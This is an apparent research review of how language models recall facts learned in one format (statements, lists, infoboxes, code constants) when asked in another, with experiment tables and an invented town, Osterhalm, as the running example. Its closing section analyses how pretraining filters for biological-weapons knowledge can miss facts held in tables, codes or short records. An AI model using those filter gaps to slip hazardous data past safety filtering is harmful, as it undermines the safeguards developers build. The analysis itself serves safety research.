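The five-form model's success is narrower than 0.977 suggests. The list entry differs only by a hyphen from "Capital of A: B", a form the model had practised. The model scored only 0.165 and 0.227 on "X's capital is" and "X capital:", which share no two consecutive tokens with any practised form. None of the eight requests is a question, so the experiment doesn't measure prose recall directly.

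The last few words before the answer affected accuracy most. When the researchers replaced the colon in the list entry with "is", the statement-only model's accuracy rose from 0.000 to 0.948. In a larger set of sixteen requests, accuracy tended to be higher when more of the request's final words matched the end of the training sentence. The name of the relation also mattered. The model scored 0.891 on "The capital in X is" but only 0.187 on "The main city of X is", even though the second ends more like the training sentence. Putting 30 tokens of unrelated text before a request had little effect.

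### What the earlier practice has to contain

The practice facts don't have to be true, or even about capitals. In one version, the researchers paired every country in the earlier training with another country's capital, using only the form "Capital of A: B". The model scored 0.639 on list entries for the new capitals. When the earlier training was on currencies instead, it scored 0.900. The two training texts differed in length and in the forms they used, so the gap between the scores is hard to interpret. But both scores are far above 0.000, and neither text contained correct information about any capital, so the model had evidently learned something about the layout that it could apply to other facts.

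A small amount of practice had a large effect. In another experiment, Jang and colleagues gave the model only statements in the first stage and wrote some of the new capitals in all five forms in the second. They tested it on capitals that it had seen only as statements:

| New capitals written in five forms | "The capital of X:" | "- Capital of X:" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.024 | 0.000 |
| 1% | 0.508 | 0.122 |
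| 5% | 0.718 | 0.381 |
| 20% | 0.880 | 0.744 |

One percent is about ten capitals. When the researchers instead reworded the statements for 5% of the capitals, for example as "X's capital is Y", the model scored only 0.003 on list entries. Varied sentences had helped much more in Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments, probably because those models first had to learn to attach each value to a name. In a statement with one country and one capital, the capital can hardly be attached to anything else, so this model's problem was a lack of practice with the list layout.

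Some pretrained models need less practice. These are the scores on list entries for four models after the same kind of training:

| Model | Statements only | Five forms |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.000 | 0.977 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.040 | 0.997 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.048 | 0.997 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.603 | 0.997 |

Size can't explain Qwen's 0.603, because Pythia-1.4B is about as large. Jang and colleagues suggest that the result depends on what a model learned about a request form in pretraining. They did not test large models or commercial chatbots, which were trained on far more lists, tables and questions than Pythia-410M was, so the score of 0.000 is probably a poor estimate of how such models would do.

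Recall can also depend on the kind of answer. When Pythia-410M learned five relations together from statements alone, it scored 0.344 on list entries for birth years but at most 0.038 for capitals, currencies, populations and founders. The researchers note that the model gives a year more readily after a colon.

### The state just before the answer

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. The model predicts the next token from the vectors at the last position. In "- Capital of X:", the last token is the colon. Jang and colleagues call the vector there the context state, and they tested whether it caused the failures.

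They ran the statement-only model on "The capital of X is" and saved the vector for "is" at an early layer. They then ran the model on the list entry and replaced the colon's vector with the saved one. Accuracy rose from 0.000 to 0.963. A random vector of the same size had no effect, and neither did replacing the vector for the country's name. The reverse swap, which put the colon's vector into the statement, reduced accuracy from 0.997 to 0.023.

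To test whether the saved vector carried the answer, the researchers took the vector from a statement about a different country, and accuracy was still 0.951. Vectors from sentences about another relation worked almost as well (0.946 for currencies and 0.928 for populations). A vector from a sentence about one country's currency can't contain another country's capital, so the model must already have had the capital stored in its weights.

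Part of this effect comes from the word "is" alone. At the first layer, swapping the vectors is the same as swapping the words. At the fourth, a vector from "The weather today is" still raised accuracy to 0.734. By the sixth, that vector gave an accuracy of only 0.018, while vectors from sentences about countries still gave 0.70 to 0.78. In these later layers, the useful vector seems to reflect both the sentence's ending and the presence of a subject to look up.

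A much simpler change worked nearly as well. The researchers subtracted the average vector for "The value of X:" from the one for "The value of X is" and added the difference to the vector in the list entry. This raised accuracy from 0.000 to 0.921 in Pythia-410M and from 0.603 to 0.993 in Qwen. Since neither phrase mentions capitals, the difference between them could not have specified which fact to retrieve.

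Shifting the vectors during training also improved later recall. Jang and colleagues trained a statement-only model on the usual sentences, but in most of them they shifted the vector before the capital toward its typical value in a list entry, a label or a question. With no shift at test time, the model scored 0.943 on "The capital of X:", compared with 0.024 after normal training and 0.100 after random shifts. In Qwen, random shifts helped much more, raising accuracy from 0.482 to 0.722, but targeted shifts raised it to 0.993.

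The experiment shows that a model's internal state when it learns a fact affects which requests later retrieve it. It doesn't show that the model could now answer any request, because all of the forms used for the targeted shifts end in a colon, as the test request does. For an infobox field, the relevant state is the one just after "birth_place =". If the model processes that label much as it does "was born in", a value learned after one should be easy to recall after the other.

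### The direction that remains untested

A model that has seen a fact only in a database record has to recall it in a sentence. Jang and colleagues tested the opposite direction, teaching every tested fact as a statement, either alone or with other forms. None of their experiments, including those in the appendices, taught a fact only as "Capital of X: Y" and then asked for it in a sentence.

If the same mechanism works in this direction, a model that has learned "Osterhalm" only after "birth_place =" may fail to produce it after "Maren Tolvik was born in". A little training on other people's infoboxes and biographies should then fix most of the problem. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with meaningless relation tokens, a Qwen model answered many more reworded questions after training on other facts, which fits this prediction. But pretrained models have usually been trained on more prose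 than records, which could make it easier to recall a fact in a sentence after learning it from a record than to recall it in a list after learning it from a sentence.

A chatbot can also word its answer in different ways. If asked where Tolvik was born, it could begin with "She was born in" or with "Birthplace:", and the second may be closer to the record it learned. A user can request the second format, for example by telling the chatbot to fill in an infobox. A score based on one short answer to one question would miss facts that the model can give in this way.

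### Practice with questions before new documents

Two years earlier, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, had found a similar benefit from prior practice using real articles and questions. They collected the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about subjects from 2023, which Meta's Llama 2 models mostly didn't know about. A language model wrote roughly five questions per article. The researchers used 1,720 film articles and their questions for practice, then tested Llama 2 on questions about 256 other films.

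They varied the order of the training material. The table gives the percentage of test questions that the models answered with an exact match:

| Training, in order | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| Test articles | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| Practice and test articles, then practice questions | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| Practice questions, then test articles | 28.6 | 49.7 |
| Everything mixed together | 39.4 | 57.1 |
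| Practice questions with their articles, then test articles | 45.4 | 62.7 |

The third row is the usual order for making a chatbot, with documents first and questions later. The researchers trained the model until it could predict the articles' text almost perfectly, so poor memorization doesn't explain its low score. Forgetting the test articles during the question stage doesn't explain it either, because the 7B model still scored only 30.2% when the researchers included those articles again in that stage.

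Practice worked best when the training data paired questions with their articles. With practice on questions alone, the 7B model gained only one point over training on the test articles, though the 70B model gained eight. Practice on articles without questions didn't help (26.9%). The 7B model scored 48.1%, the best result for a model of that size, when it trained first on the practice questions, then on those questions with their articles, and finally on the test articles.

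Pairing seems to have mattered more here than in the experiments with capitals, where even incorrect practice facts helped a lot. One likely reason is that articles are harder to learn from than single statements. The article on the film *Oppenheimer* contains the words "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame", and the model has to work out from earlier text which film she edited. A table row with no column names nearby poses a similar problem, while a triple is more like a statement about a capital. Paired examples may therefore matter more for learning facts from tables than from triples, but none of these experiments used either.

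The benefit also carried over between subjects. When the practice articles and questions were about subjects other than film, the 7B model scored 36.9% on the film questions, compared with 23.6% when the questions came last. The researchers then took the model that had practised on these other subjects and trained it on invented biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li. It answered 58.1% of questions about the biographies correctly, compared with 29.6% for a model without the practice. The 29.6% score suggests that pretrained models also have trouble extracting facts from biographies, but less than models trained from scratch do.

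A developer who updates an existing chatbot with new documents roughly follows the more favorable order, because the chatbot has already practised answering questions. If the new documents include database exports, the chatbot may answer questions about them better than a model that saw them before any practice. Jiang and colleagues tested only articles and biographies, so this is a guess for database records.

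### Questions, articles and numbers

Zhao and colleagues found in experiments on Gemini 1.5 that training on one format can help with a second format more than training on the second helps with the first. They fine-tuned nearly 700 models on about 350 training sets, each containing 20, 200 or 4,000 invented facts, and gave each model six kinds of test. The training formats included questions with answers, longer conversations, Wikipedia-style articles and worked reasoning problems, with about 10,000 characters of text for each fact. They tested only with items that Gemini answered correctly five times out of five when the prompt contained the necessary information.

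Models usually did best when the test resembled the training format. But models trained on questions were better at filling in blanks in Wikipedia-style articles than models trained on such articles. Article-trained models did not outperform question-trained models on questions, and they did especially badly on direct questions. The training text was about the same length across formats, so length can't explain the difference. This is another reason not to assume that results for going from statements to lists also apply in the other direction.

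Zhao and colleagues also compared numerical facts (a football referee issued 317 yellow cards in his career) with categorical ones (fossils of one species often occur near those of another). In the tests with 20 facts per training set, the numerical facts were consistently harder to learn, and the gap was particularly large after training on articles. The models nearly always gave a number of the right order of magnitude, but rarely one very close to the right answer. One model, for example, gave the number of donors to a campaign as 912 instead of 578.

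The researchers had no convincing explanation for this gap. The articles may be partly responsible. One of their sample articles, about a shrub, contains more than a dozen figures in two paragraphs, including altitude range, rainfall, stem length, lifespan and seed count. To answer a question about one of these, the model must have connected the number with the right property, not just with the numbers around it. A table of measurements creates much the same difficulty. The result suggests that a model may recall names from a table more reliably than exact measurements, though it might still get the approximate size of a measurement right.

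Accuracy also fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the researchers increased the amount of training text in proportion and trained for more passes. They fine-tuned their models on small datasets and caution that the results may not apply to pretraining.

### Facts tied to a style of text

The experiments above all changed the request, but Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *CASCADE Your Datasets for Cross-Mode Knowledge Retrieval of Language Models*, changed only the text around it. They used random sequences rather than facts, each 8 to 512 tokens long and built from eight special tokens that appeared nowhere else. They inserted 32 sequences into Wikipedia text and another 32 into TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and trained a 162-million-parameter model on both. Each sequence appeared 8,192 times per pass, always in the same style of text.

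The researchers tested the model on new passages in either style, each ending with the first few tokens of a sequence, just enough to identify it. They measured how much probability the model gave to the rest of the sequence. After two passes over the training data, the model did poorly when a sequence followed text in the wrong style. It had apparently learned to use the style as a clue to the sequence, much as the biography models used a person's university as a clue to the employer.

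Zhou and Zhang then inserted half of each style's sequences into the other style as well, and tested the model on the remaining half, which still occurred in only one style. They report the average natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token. When the inserted story sequences appeared a quarter as often in Wikipedia text as in stories, the average for the held-out story sequences in Wikipedia text was −0.00221. That corresponds to a probability of about 0.998 per token (*e*<sup>−0.00221</sup>). At that rate, the probability of getting 100 tokens right in a row is about 0.80 (*e*<sup>−0.221</sup>).

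The same conversion gives these estimates for 100 tokens:

| Insertions into the other style | Story sequence after Wikipedia text | Wikipedia sequence after a story |
|---|---|---|
| As often as in the original style | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Half as often | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| A quarter as often | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| None, but eight times as many passes | 0.22 | 0.62 |

Zhou and Zhang conclude that rewriting a dataset in this way takes too much effort to be practical, partly because the log probabilities were still at least ten times worse than in the original style, even with equal numbers of insertions. But the difference in probability is tiny. At 0.998 per token, the model would produce a three-token name correctly over 99% of the time. It could do somewhat worse on short names than this average suggests, because the surrounding style probably matters most for the first tokens after the hint. Even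 so, these results don't support the claim that rewriting is impractical for short facts.

The amount of rewriting was also moderate in one respect. Half the sequences were inserted a quarter as often as they originally occurred, which made one new insertion for every eight original occurrences. Language models can now do much of the work of finding and rewriting facts, which Zhou and Zhang worried people would have to do. O'Neill and colleagues used one to write all their varied training examples. The stronger objection is that half of all the sequences had to appear in both styles. The experiment didn't test whether 5% would have been enough, as it nearly was for some requests in the experiments with capitals.

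Many facts in ordinary web data appear both in tables and in articles, so some of the rewriting already exists. It is unclear whether there are enough of these pairs to help a model recall in prose the facts that appear only in tables. Zhou and Zhang's results are encouraging if a developer wants the model to recall such facts and worrying if not. The evidence is indirect, though, because the model only had to continue an identical string, not translate a record into other words.

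Zhou and Zhang also found a method that needed no rewriting. They trained the model on windows of 8 to 1,024 tokens and combined its predictions from all of them. A sequence often filled at least half of a shorter window, leaving little room for the style to serve as a clue. With this method, the estimated probability of reproducing 100 tokens after text in the wrong style was above 0.999. The method took about eight times as long as ordinary training, but ordinary training for that long produced the much lower results in the last row of the table.

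This matters for long data files because a row in the middle of a CSV file always has other rows around it. A model trained only on long windows might come to depend on those rows, which a user's question doesn't include. But models don't always depend so strongly on surrounding text. The models that learned new capitals among Wikipedia sentences could complete the statements without any of that text in the prompt.

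Zhou and Zhang tested GPT-4o for the same effect by giving it Wikipedia passages with a blank to fill in, then the same passages rewritten as bedtime stories. For the occupation and employer of the writer Ted Chiang's father, accuracy fell from 78.3% to 28.5%. For a singer's first four albums, it fell from 93.3% to 62.0%. The examples were hand-picked, and a bedtime story may encourage a model to make things up. The story about Chiang invited the child to imagine Chiang's father's "wondrous occupation", and in one response GPT-4o invented a job for him as an engineer at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

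### Why a failed request doesn't show that a fact is absent

A model that gives only wrong answers about a subject may still know facts about it. In the experiments with capitals, the statement-only model correctly completed almost all of the statements about the 300 capitals but none of the list entries. A developer who tested it only with list entries could have concluded that it knew none of the capitals. Changing a colon to "is" was enough to show otherwise, without access to the model's weights.

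A model can also assign a raised probability to a fact that no question retrieves, as O'Neill and colleagues found with facts their models had apparently forgotten. But they measured only one statement per fact, and they did not show that the models could still be made to produce those facts. A raised probability is evidence that something remains in the weights, but what remains may be too little to produce an answer.

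A more reliable test would start with the record itself, if the tester has it, and give the model the text up to the value. It would then try labels, lists, statements and questions with different endings. To rule out lucky guesses, the tester should make the same requests about people whose records were never in the training data. A tester with access to the probabilities can also check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the true value than to other plausible ones.

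If all of these fail, the tester could fine-tune a copy of the model on a few unrelated facts in the desired request form and ask again. Jang and colleagues' results with wrong capitals suggest that this practice can work without teaching the model anything true about the subject. A large improvement on the tested facts, with none on the control records, would mean that the model had stored those facts but couldn't retrieve them. If the model still doesn't improve, it more likely lacks the facts, but it could have stored them in a way that none of these requests reaches, such as under a Wikidata code that it can't recall from the name.

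## Constants and functions in source code

A name in a computer program can be as hard to interpret as a Wikidata code, because programmers can call a value almost anything they like. A program can also contain a fact in three quite different ways. It can state a value, describe the value in a comment, or include only the results of a calculation, from which a reader could work out the rule. These lines about the invented town of Osterhalm include an example of each:

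```
Constant              OSTERHALM_HARBOUR_DEPTH_M = 14
  abbreviated         ohd = 14

Comment               # Osterhalm's harbour is 14 metres deep.
                      ohd = 14

Results               osterhalm_ferry_fare(3)   17
                      osterhalm_ferry_fare(5)   23
                      osterhalm_ferry_fare(8)   32
  abbreviated         f(3)   17
```

The fares fit a simple rule, 8 plus 3 for each zone, although no line states it.

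### What the names contribute

A constant is a value that a program keeps under a fixed name. The name `OSTERHALM_HARBOUR_DEPTH_M` includes the subject, the relation and the unit, and the value comes straight after it. The line is much like a triple, so the experiments with triples and single statements are probably the best guide to how models recall constants. The main difference is the spelling. A tokenizer may split `OSTERHALM_HARBOUR` into different pieces from "Osterhalm harbour", so the model must also have learned that the two spellings mean the same thing.

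A model trained on `ohd = 14` can learn only that 14 follows `ohd`. Wu and colleagues' model handled an unreadable relation, but the placeholder for it always meant the same thing and came after a readable name. In `ohd = 14`, the subject is unreadable too, and another programmer may use `ohd` for something else.

The rest of the program may explain the abbreviation, but the explanation has to come before the value. Suppose a later line prints "Too deep for Osterhalm harbour" when a ship's draught exceeds `ohd`. This message comes after the value, so it doesn't train a decoder-only model to produce 14 after "Osterhalm". A heading at the top of the file that names the harbour could train the model to do this.

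Dictionary entries such as `"Osterhalm": 14` are more likely to keep the subject readable, because programs look up entries by the exact text of the key. Tools that compress JavaScript for websites shorten many variable names but leave quoted text unchanged. The relation may still be missing, as in this entry, which doesn't show that 14 is a depth.

Comments are notes for human readers. Python programmers also write docstrings, which are descriptions in quotation marks at the start of a function. The comment `# Osterhalm's harbour is 14 metres deep` is an ordinary sentence apart from the `#`, so the findings about sentences apply to it, and abbreviating the name of the variable below it does no harm. It also forms a paired example with the constant. But many comments only explain what a value means ("harbour depth in metres") and leave the number to the code, so the model has to learn the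 fact from the comment and the code together. A limited search found no experiments on recall of facts from comments or docstrings.

If a programmer renames the function `osterhalm_ferry_fare` to `f`, a model can still learn the rule from the function's results, but not that the rule concerns ferries. These results often appear in tests, which check that a function gives the expected output for certain inputs. If the file also includes the function's definition, with a line such as `return 8 + 3 * zones`, the model can read the rule instead of inferring it.

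### Learning a rule from its results

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, studied whether a model can learn something that its training data never states but that many separate examples imply. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on short Python programs that used 19 arithmetic functions with meaningless six-letter names. One program imported `kwoats`, applied it to −75 and printed the result, and the model had to predict the output, −19. (The function divides by 4 and rounds down.)

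The model never saw a definition or description of any function. It trained on 96,000 programs. About half were simple runs like this one, with inputs from −99 to 98, so the model saw each function with each input about 13 times. The other half used only eight of the 19 functions, combining them or adding numbers to their outputs. The researchers repeated the training ten times with new names.

They then asked the model questions such as "What function does gtipfi compute?", requested a one-line Python definition, and ran that definition on a range of inputs to check it. As a baseline, they measured how often the model gave the same definition when asked about other functions. A model that picked one of the 19 definitions at random would score about 5%.

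The models could define most of the simple functions, but their accuracy varied in ways that are hard to explain. They defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. They often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so they had apparently learned that the function adds a small number but couldn't give the exact number. They also struggled with functions that multiply the input and then add a constant. Models trained on a separate set of functions did well even with x + 883, so unfamiliar constants were not an obstacle in themselves.

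The random names sometimes caused errors. A model asked about a function called `pyalvt` responded with the kind of text Python prints for a function object, including a memory address, instead of a definition. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that names beginning with "py" made the model misinterpret the task.

This test only partly measures prose recall, because a Python definition is not a sentence. In another test, the model chose among five descriptions in words, such as "Adds 5 to the input", and again did better than the baseline. But the researchers put a line importing the function before each question, a cue from the model's training that an ordinary user wouldn't provide.

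The models could also give an input that would produce a particular output, even though the input came first in every training example. Models trained on biographies had failed at reverse lookups. A model that has learned that a function adds 14 can find the input by subtracting 14, but it can't calculate a person's name from a birthplace.

To check whether the models might be recalling examples when asked, the researchers put up to 200 examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model without this training. That model had to answer without written reasoning and did worse overall, so the fine-tuned models had probably learned the rules during training.

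### Constants that no program printed

In another experiment, Treutlein and colleagues invented eight constants, each with a random five-letter name and a value of 0 or 1. Every training program added up four, five or six of them, with repeats allowed, and printed 1 if the total was odd or 0 if it was even. No program printed a constant on its own. After training GPT-3.5 on 32,000 examples, the researchers asked it for the values both in Python and in English ("What is the value of X2?"). It gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

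Some of the programs revealed the value of a constant on their own. For example, if a program adds A, B, A, C and B, then A and B each appear twice and contribute an even amount, so the output is the value of C. If the three lengths were equally common, about 6% of the programs, or roughly 1,900, reduced to one constant in this way. The model still had to learn that repeated constants cancel out, but it may not have needed to combine many programs to work out a value.

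This is the closest result to recall of a constant in prose, and it is encouraging but limited. The model learned only from code and outputs, then answered a question in English without being fine-tuned on such questions. But each constant had only two possible values, and the question used the constant's name from the code, again after a line importing it, whereas a question about Osterhalm's harbour would not mention `ohd`.

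### Working out what a name refers to

A model can sometimes work out what a meaningless name refers to. Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on sentences, not code, that gave distances and directions between known cities and five cities with labels such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the labelled ones. When asked which city a label stood for, the models were right 56% of the time on average.

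The five cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers chose famous cities because the models were strongly biased towards them, and would answer Istanbul even when the distances matched Ankara. A model is therefore more likely to recover a famous name such as Paris from an abbreviation in code than an obscure one such as Osterhalm. The model also had about 5,000 examples for each label, far more than a typical program would contain for an abbreviated constant.

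A model can sometimes identify a function that has no name. In another experiment, the researchers generated each example with one of two unnamed functions and gave no hint that there were two. The models were poor at picking out both functions from a list of five, but they did better than the baseline.

The researchers used old models, namely versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and early 2024 and, for the constants, Llama 3 from 2024. They didn't train GPT-4 on the named functions because of the cost, but it outperformed GPT-3.5 on the four tasks where they compared the two. Newer models may do considerably better, although the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was better at stating the constants than the 70-billion-parameter version. A limited search found no replications or extensions from 2025 or 2026. The related studies that *Beyond Prediction* (2026) reviews mostly concern models that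 infer rules from examples in the prompt, which doesn't test what a model learned in training.

### Why rules are a poor guide to stated constants

A model that can infer a rule won't necessarily remember a constant it saw once. Learning that a function adds 14 improves the model's predictions for every input, so thousands of examples push the weights toward the same rule. Learning that Osterhalm's harbour is 14 metres deep improves only the predictions where that number appears. The model also already knows how to add, but it has to store the harbour's depth as a new, arbitrary fact. Exact numbers were hard for Gemini models to learn even from prose.

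A model that fails to infer a rule may still be able to recall a stated constant. The model that couldn't define x + 5 had to work out the 5 from pairs of inputs and outputs, whereas a model trained on `OSTERHALM_HARBOUR_DEPTH_M = 14` sees the value itself. The first model might also have learned to apply the rule without being able to state it.

The results make it unlikely that models are generally unable to state in English what they learned from code. Before these experiments, GPT-3.5 had presumably been trained on a lot of code alongside explanations of it. That training could also help with constants, but the experiments don't show how much it helps when a value has appeared only a few times.

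### Tracing answers back to training documents

Researchers can also start with a model's answer and look for the training documents that made it more likely. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they used 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions, and for each question they ranked a sample of 5 million passages (about 2.5 billion tokens) from the pretraining data.

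Removing each passage and retraining the model would be far too expensive, so they estimated its effect with an influence function:

```
influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)
```

Here θ is the model's weights, L(x, θ) is its prediction error on passage x, and f is the log-probability of the answer. H describes how the slope of the training error changes as the weights change. −H⁻¹∇L(x, θ) estimates how the weights would shift if the passage counted slightly more in training, and multiplying by ∇f(θ)ᵀ gives the estimated change in the answer's log-probability.

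To check the influence estimates, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples. Its accuracy was 38% when they retrained it without the 2,000 examples estimated to be most influential, compared with 57% without 2,000 random examples. The estimates evidently identify useful training examples, at least in fine-tuning.

Ruis and colleagues found the answer in the 500 most influential passages for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. The passages they reproduce are prose. A list of trivia questions gives the height of Everest, and a pest-control company's page explains that housefly larvae are called maggots. They don't report tracing any factual answer to code alone.

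Among the 5,000 to 50,000 most influential passages, code appeared about half as often as in the training data overall for factual questions, and about twice as often for mathematical questions. Wikipedia was overrepresented by a factor of five to six in the 50 most influential passages for factual questions.

This is weak evidence about facts that occur only in code. The questions were mostly general knowledge, such as the tallest mountain or the capital of Belgium, and a great deal of prose on the web contains the answers. Code would probably rank low for these questions even if models could recall constants well. The sample was also only a small part of the training data, so it could easily have missed a program that contained an answer.

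A high influence rank for a program would not prove that the model learned the fact there. Ruis and colleagues found that the same passages tended to influence the answers to "What is the symbol for gold on the periodic table?" and "What is the common name for the larva of a housefly?", probably because both are short "what" questions with an answer in quotation marks. A program could similarly affect an answer through its format. To trace a fact to code, researchers would need to find the value in the program and rule out other sources.

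The mathematical questions provide better evidence that models use what they learn from code. For those about the slope of a line through two points, the top 100 passages included seven different programs that calculate slopes. One was a JavaScript function containing the line `const m = (y2 - y1) / (x2 - x1)`. Its variable names are short, but the comment above that line reads "Calculate the slope". The models explained their calculations in English, so they may have learned a method from code and applied it in prose. But 13 of the influential passages gave the formula as mathematics, so code was not the only source.

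### Asking about a constant

A limited search found no direct test in which a model learned constants only from code and then answered ordinary questions about them. *CodeSimpleQA* (2025) tests factual knowledge about programming and computing, and OpenAI's o3 scored 61.2 on average. But manuals and forums explain many such facts in prose, so a model may have learned them there rather than from code. *CodeQueries* (2022) puts the code in the prompt, so it tests reading rather than recall.

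A direct test would need only a few thousand invented constants. Researchers could train copies of a model on the same values, giving each copy one format: full names, abbreviations, abbreviations below an explanatory comment, or plain sentences. They would then ask each copy the same questions in English and check whether it could complete the original lines. If names matter as much as the related experiments suggest, the copies trained on abbreviations with comments should answer about as well as those trained on sentences. The copies trained on abbreviations alone should complete the lines but answer no better than chance.

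## What a filter that reads only prose leaves in the training data

A model can learn the depth of Osterhalm harbour from the line `OSTERHALM_HARBOUR_DEPTH_M = 14` only if the line is still in the data when training begins. Before then, extraction programs turn web pages and files into plain text, and filters discard some of that text. Either step can remove the line.

### How records get into a corpus

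Some records evidently do. GPT-4's ability to recite the Titanic passenger file row by row is good evidence that copies of the file were in its training data. But a lot depends on the extraction program. A web page marks the cells of a table in HTML, and a program could turn Tolvik's row into any of these:

```
Table kept            | Maren Tolvik | 1961 | Osterhalm | hydrologist |
Cells run together    Maren Tolvik 1961 Osterhalm hydrologist
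Table dropped         (nothing)
```

A program that strips the markup from Wikipedia pages may delete the infobox or keep it with the article. People who build code corpora can leave out CSV and JSON files or include only small ones. Wikidata is in the corpus only if someone adds it, either as codes or as sentences like those in KELM, and a filter designed for prose can handle the sentences. A list of sources that includes "Wikipedia" or "code" doesn't show whether these records were kept, so a developer has to search the finished corpus for them.

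Most of the published filtering experiments used web pages. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 410 million documents from DCLM, a public collection of English web text. In a final training stage, half the text was more web pages, 23% academic papers, 17% instruction-following examples, 7% Wikipedia and 3% posts from Stack Exchange. Their data included no separate collection of code or databases. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Both datasets could include records only as part of a page, paper or post, so the results are a poor guide to filtering data files.

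In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic scanned an entire pretraining corpus for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The corpus presumably contained code as well as prose, because they checked that filtering did not hurt the model's predictions of code. They don't report how well the filter worked on code, tables or data files.

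Some developers don't filter by subject in this way. The safety filtering described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content. The developers left filters for individual harms to future work.

### What filters do with a row

The simplest subject filter is a word list. To keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 research papers and then check that each term was relevant. They dropped terms that were too common in harmless biology papers, which left 6,178. Their filter flagged any document with at least two of these terms, which came to 8.4% of the web documents.

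String matching ignores grammar, so it catches a row with two listed terms as easily as a paragraph. A long table is even easier to catch because it has more chances to contain two. A short record gets through if it has only one listed term, as does a record that uses a code or an unusual spelling that isn't on the list. A list can include codes, since one of the 6,178 terms is "kc207813", which looks like a catalogue number from a genetic database. But a list drawn from prose will include only the codes that appear in prose. For example, a list drawn from articles about Tolvik would contain "Maren Tolvik" and probably "Osterhalm", but not Q900417203.

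Chen and colleagues tried scoring each document by the density of listed names instead. This rule tends to miss long data files. A 500-word article that names Tolvik ten times mentions her once every 50 words, while a file with 10,000 rows of four cells mentions her once in 40,000 cells. Any threshold low enough to catch the file would also remove many harmless documents.

Trained classifiers don't need an exact match, but they depend on their training examples. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, ModernBERT-Large, on about 198,000 labelled documents. Almost all of their expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, which they saw as a weakness because the same knowledge could appear on the web in many other forms. So they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and they added labelled web pages. None of the rewritten versions was a table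 or a data file, and their tests don't show whether the classifier would give a row of such a file a high or a low score.

In the two-stage version, the classifier checked only the documents that the word list had flagged, and it could return them to the training data. If it failed to recognize hazardous content in a table, the table went back in. The one-stage version removed every flagged document, whatever its layout. The simpler filter may therefore be better at keeping hazardous records out of the training data, although it removes more harmless text.

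Chen and colleagues found that a classifier can do well in tests and badly on real data. They tested their classifiers on documents Claude wrote in answer to harmful and harmless questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, scoring 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flags that are correct. A much smaller model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94. Yet when the researchers filtered real pretraining data with the small model and then with a model given written instructions, the trained model's score on harmful questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the ones Claude wrote, which a CSV file resembles even less.

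Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their classifier scored each token using the text on both sides of it. They tried both removal, which replaced each flagged token with a placeholder, and loss masking, which left the token in the text but did not train the model to predict it.

Removal and loss masking can have opposite effects on whether a model learns a fact from a record. Suppose the classifier flags "Maren Tolvik" in her row but not "Osterhalm", which could be any town. Removal hides her name, so the model can't connect it with Osterhalm. Loss masking leaves her name in view, so the model still learns to predict "Osterhalm" after it. Loss masking would block the fact only if the classifier flagged the town too. The classifier could often miss values in tables, because many are ordinary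 words or numbers and lack the surrounding words that make a value's subject clearer in a sentence.

### What filtered models still knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and tested them on two selections from WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that serves as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. For one selection, they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. For the other, they never showed the model the choices together, but compared how probable it found each answer by itself. The percentages of correct answers were:

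| Filter in main training | Filter in final stage | Choices shown together | Each answer scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97 | 36.34 |
| Word list | Word list | 35.37 | 24.44 |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 33.99 | 26.77 |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.25 | 25.74 |
| Word list and classifier | Word list | 36.75 | 25.19 |

Filtering reduced scores to about chance when each answer was scored separately. With the choices shown together, the filtered models still scored roughly ten points above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers suspect that models can learn general strategies for multiple-choice questions, which would explain some of this gap. Average scores on general tests hardly changed.

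The four filters had similar effects, even though the classifier returned many flagged documents to the training data. Those documents, including any tables in them that the classifier misjudged, made little difference to these scores.

The effect in Anthropic's experiment was smaller. Chen and colleagues chose a classifier threshold of 0.939, which reduced accuracy on the harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8% without significantly hurting other abilities. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above 25%, the score expected from guessing. About two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing remained.

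Rathi and Radford's token filter had a stronger effect. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. A model trained with whole documents removed did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance.

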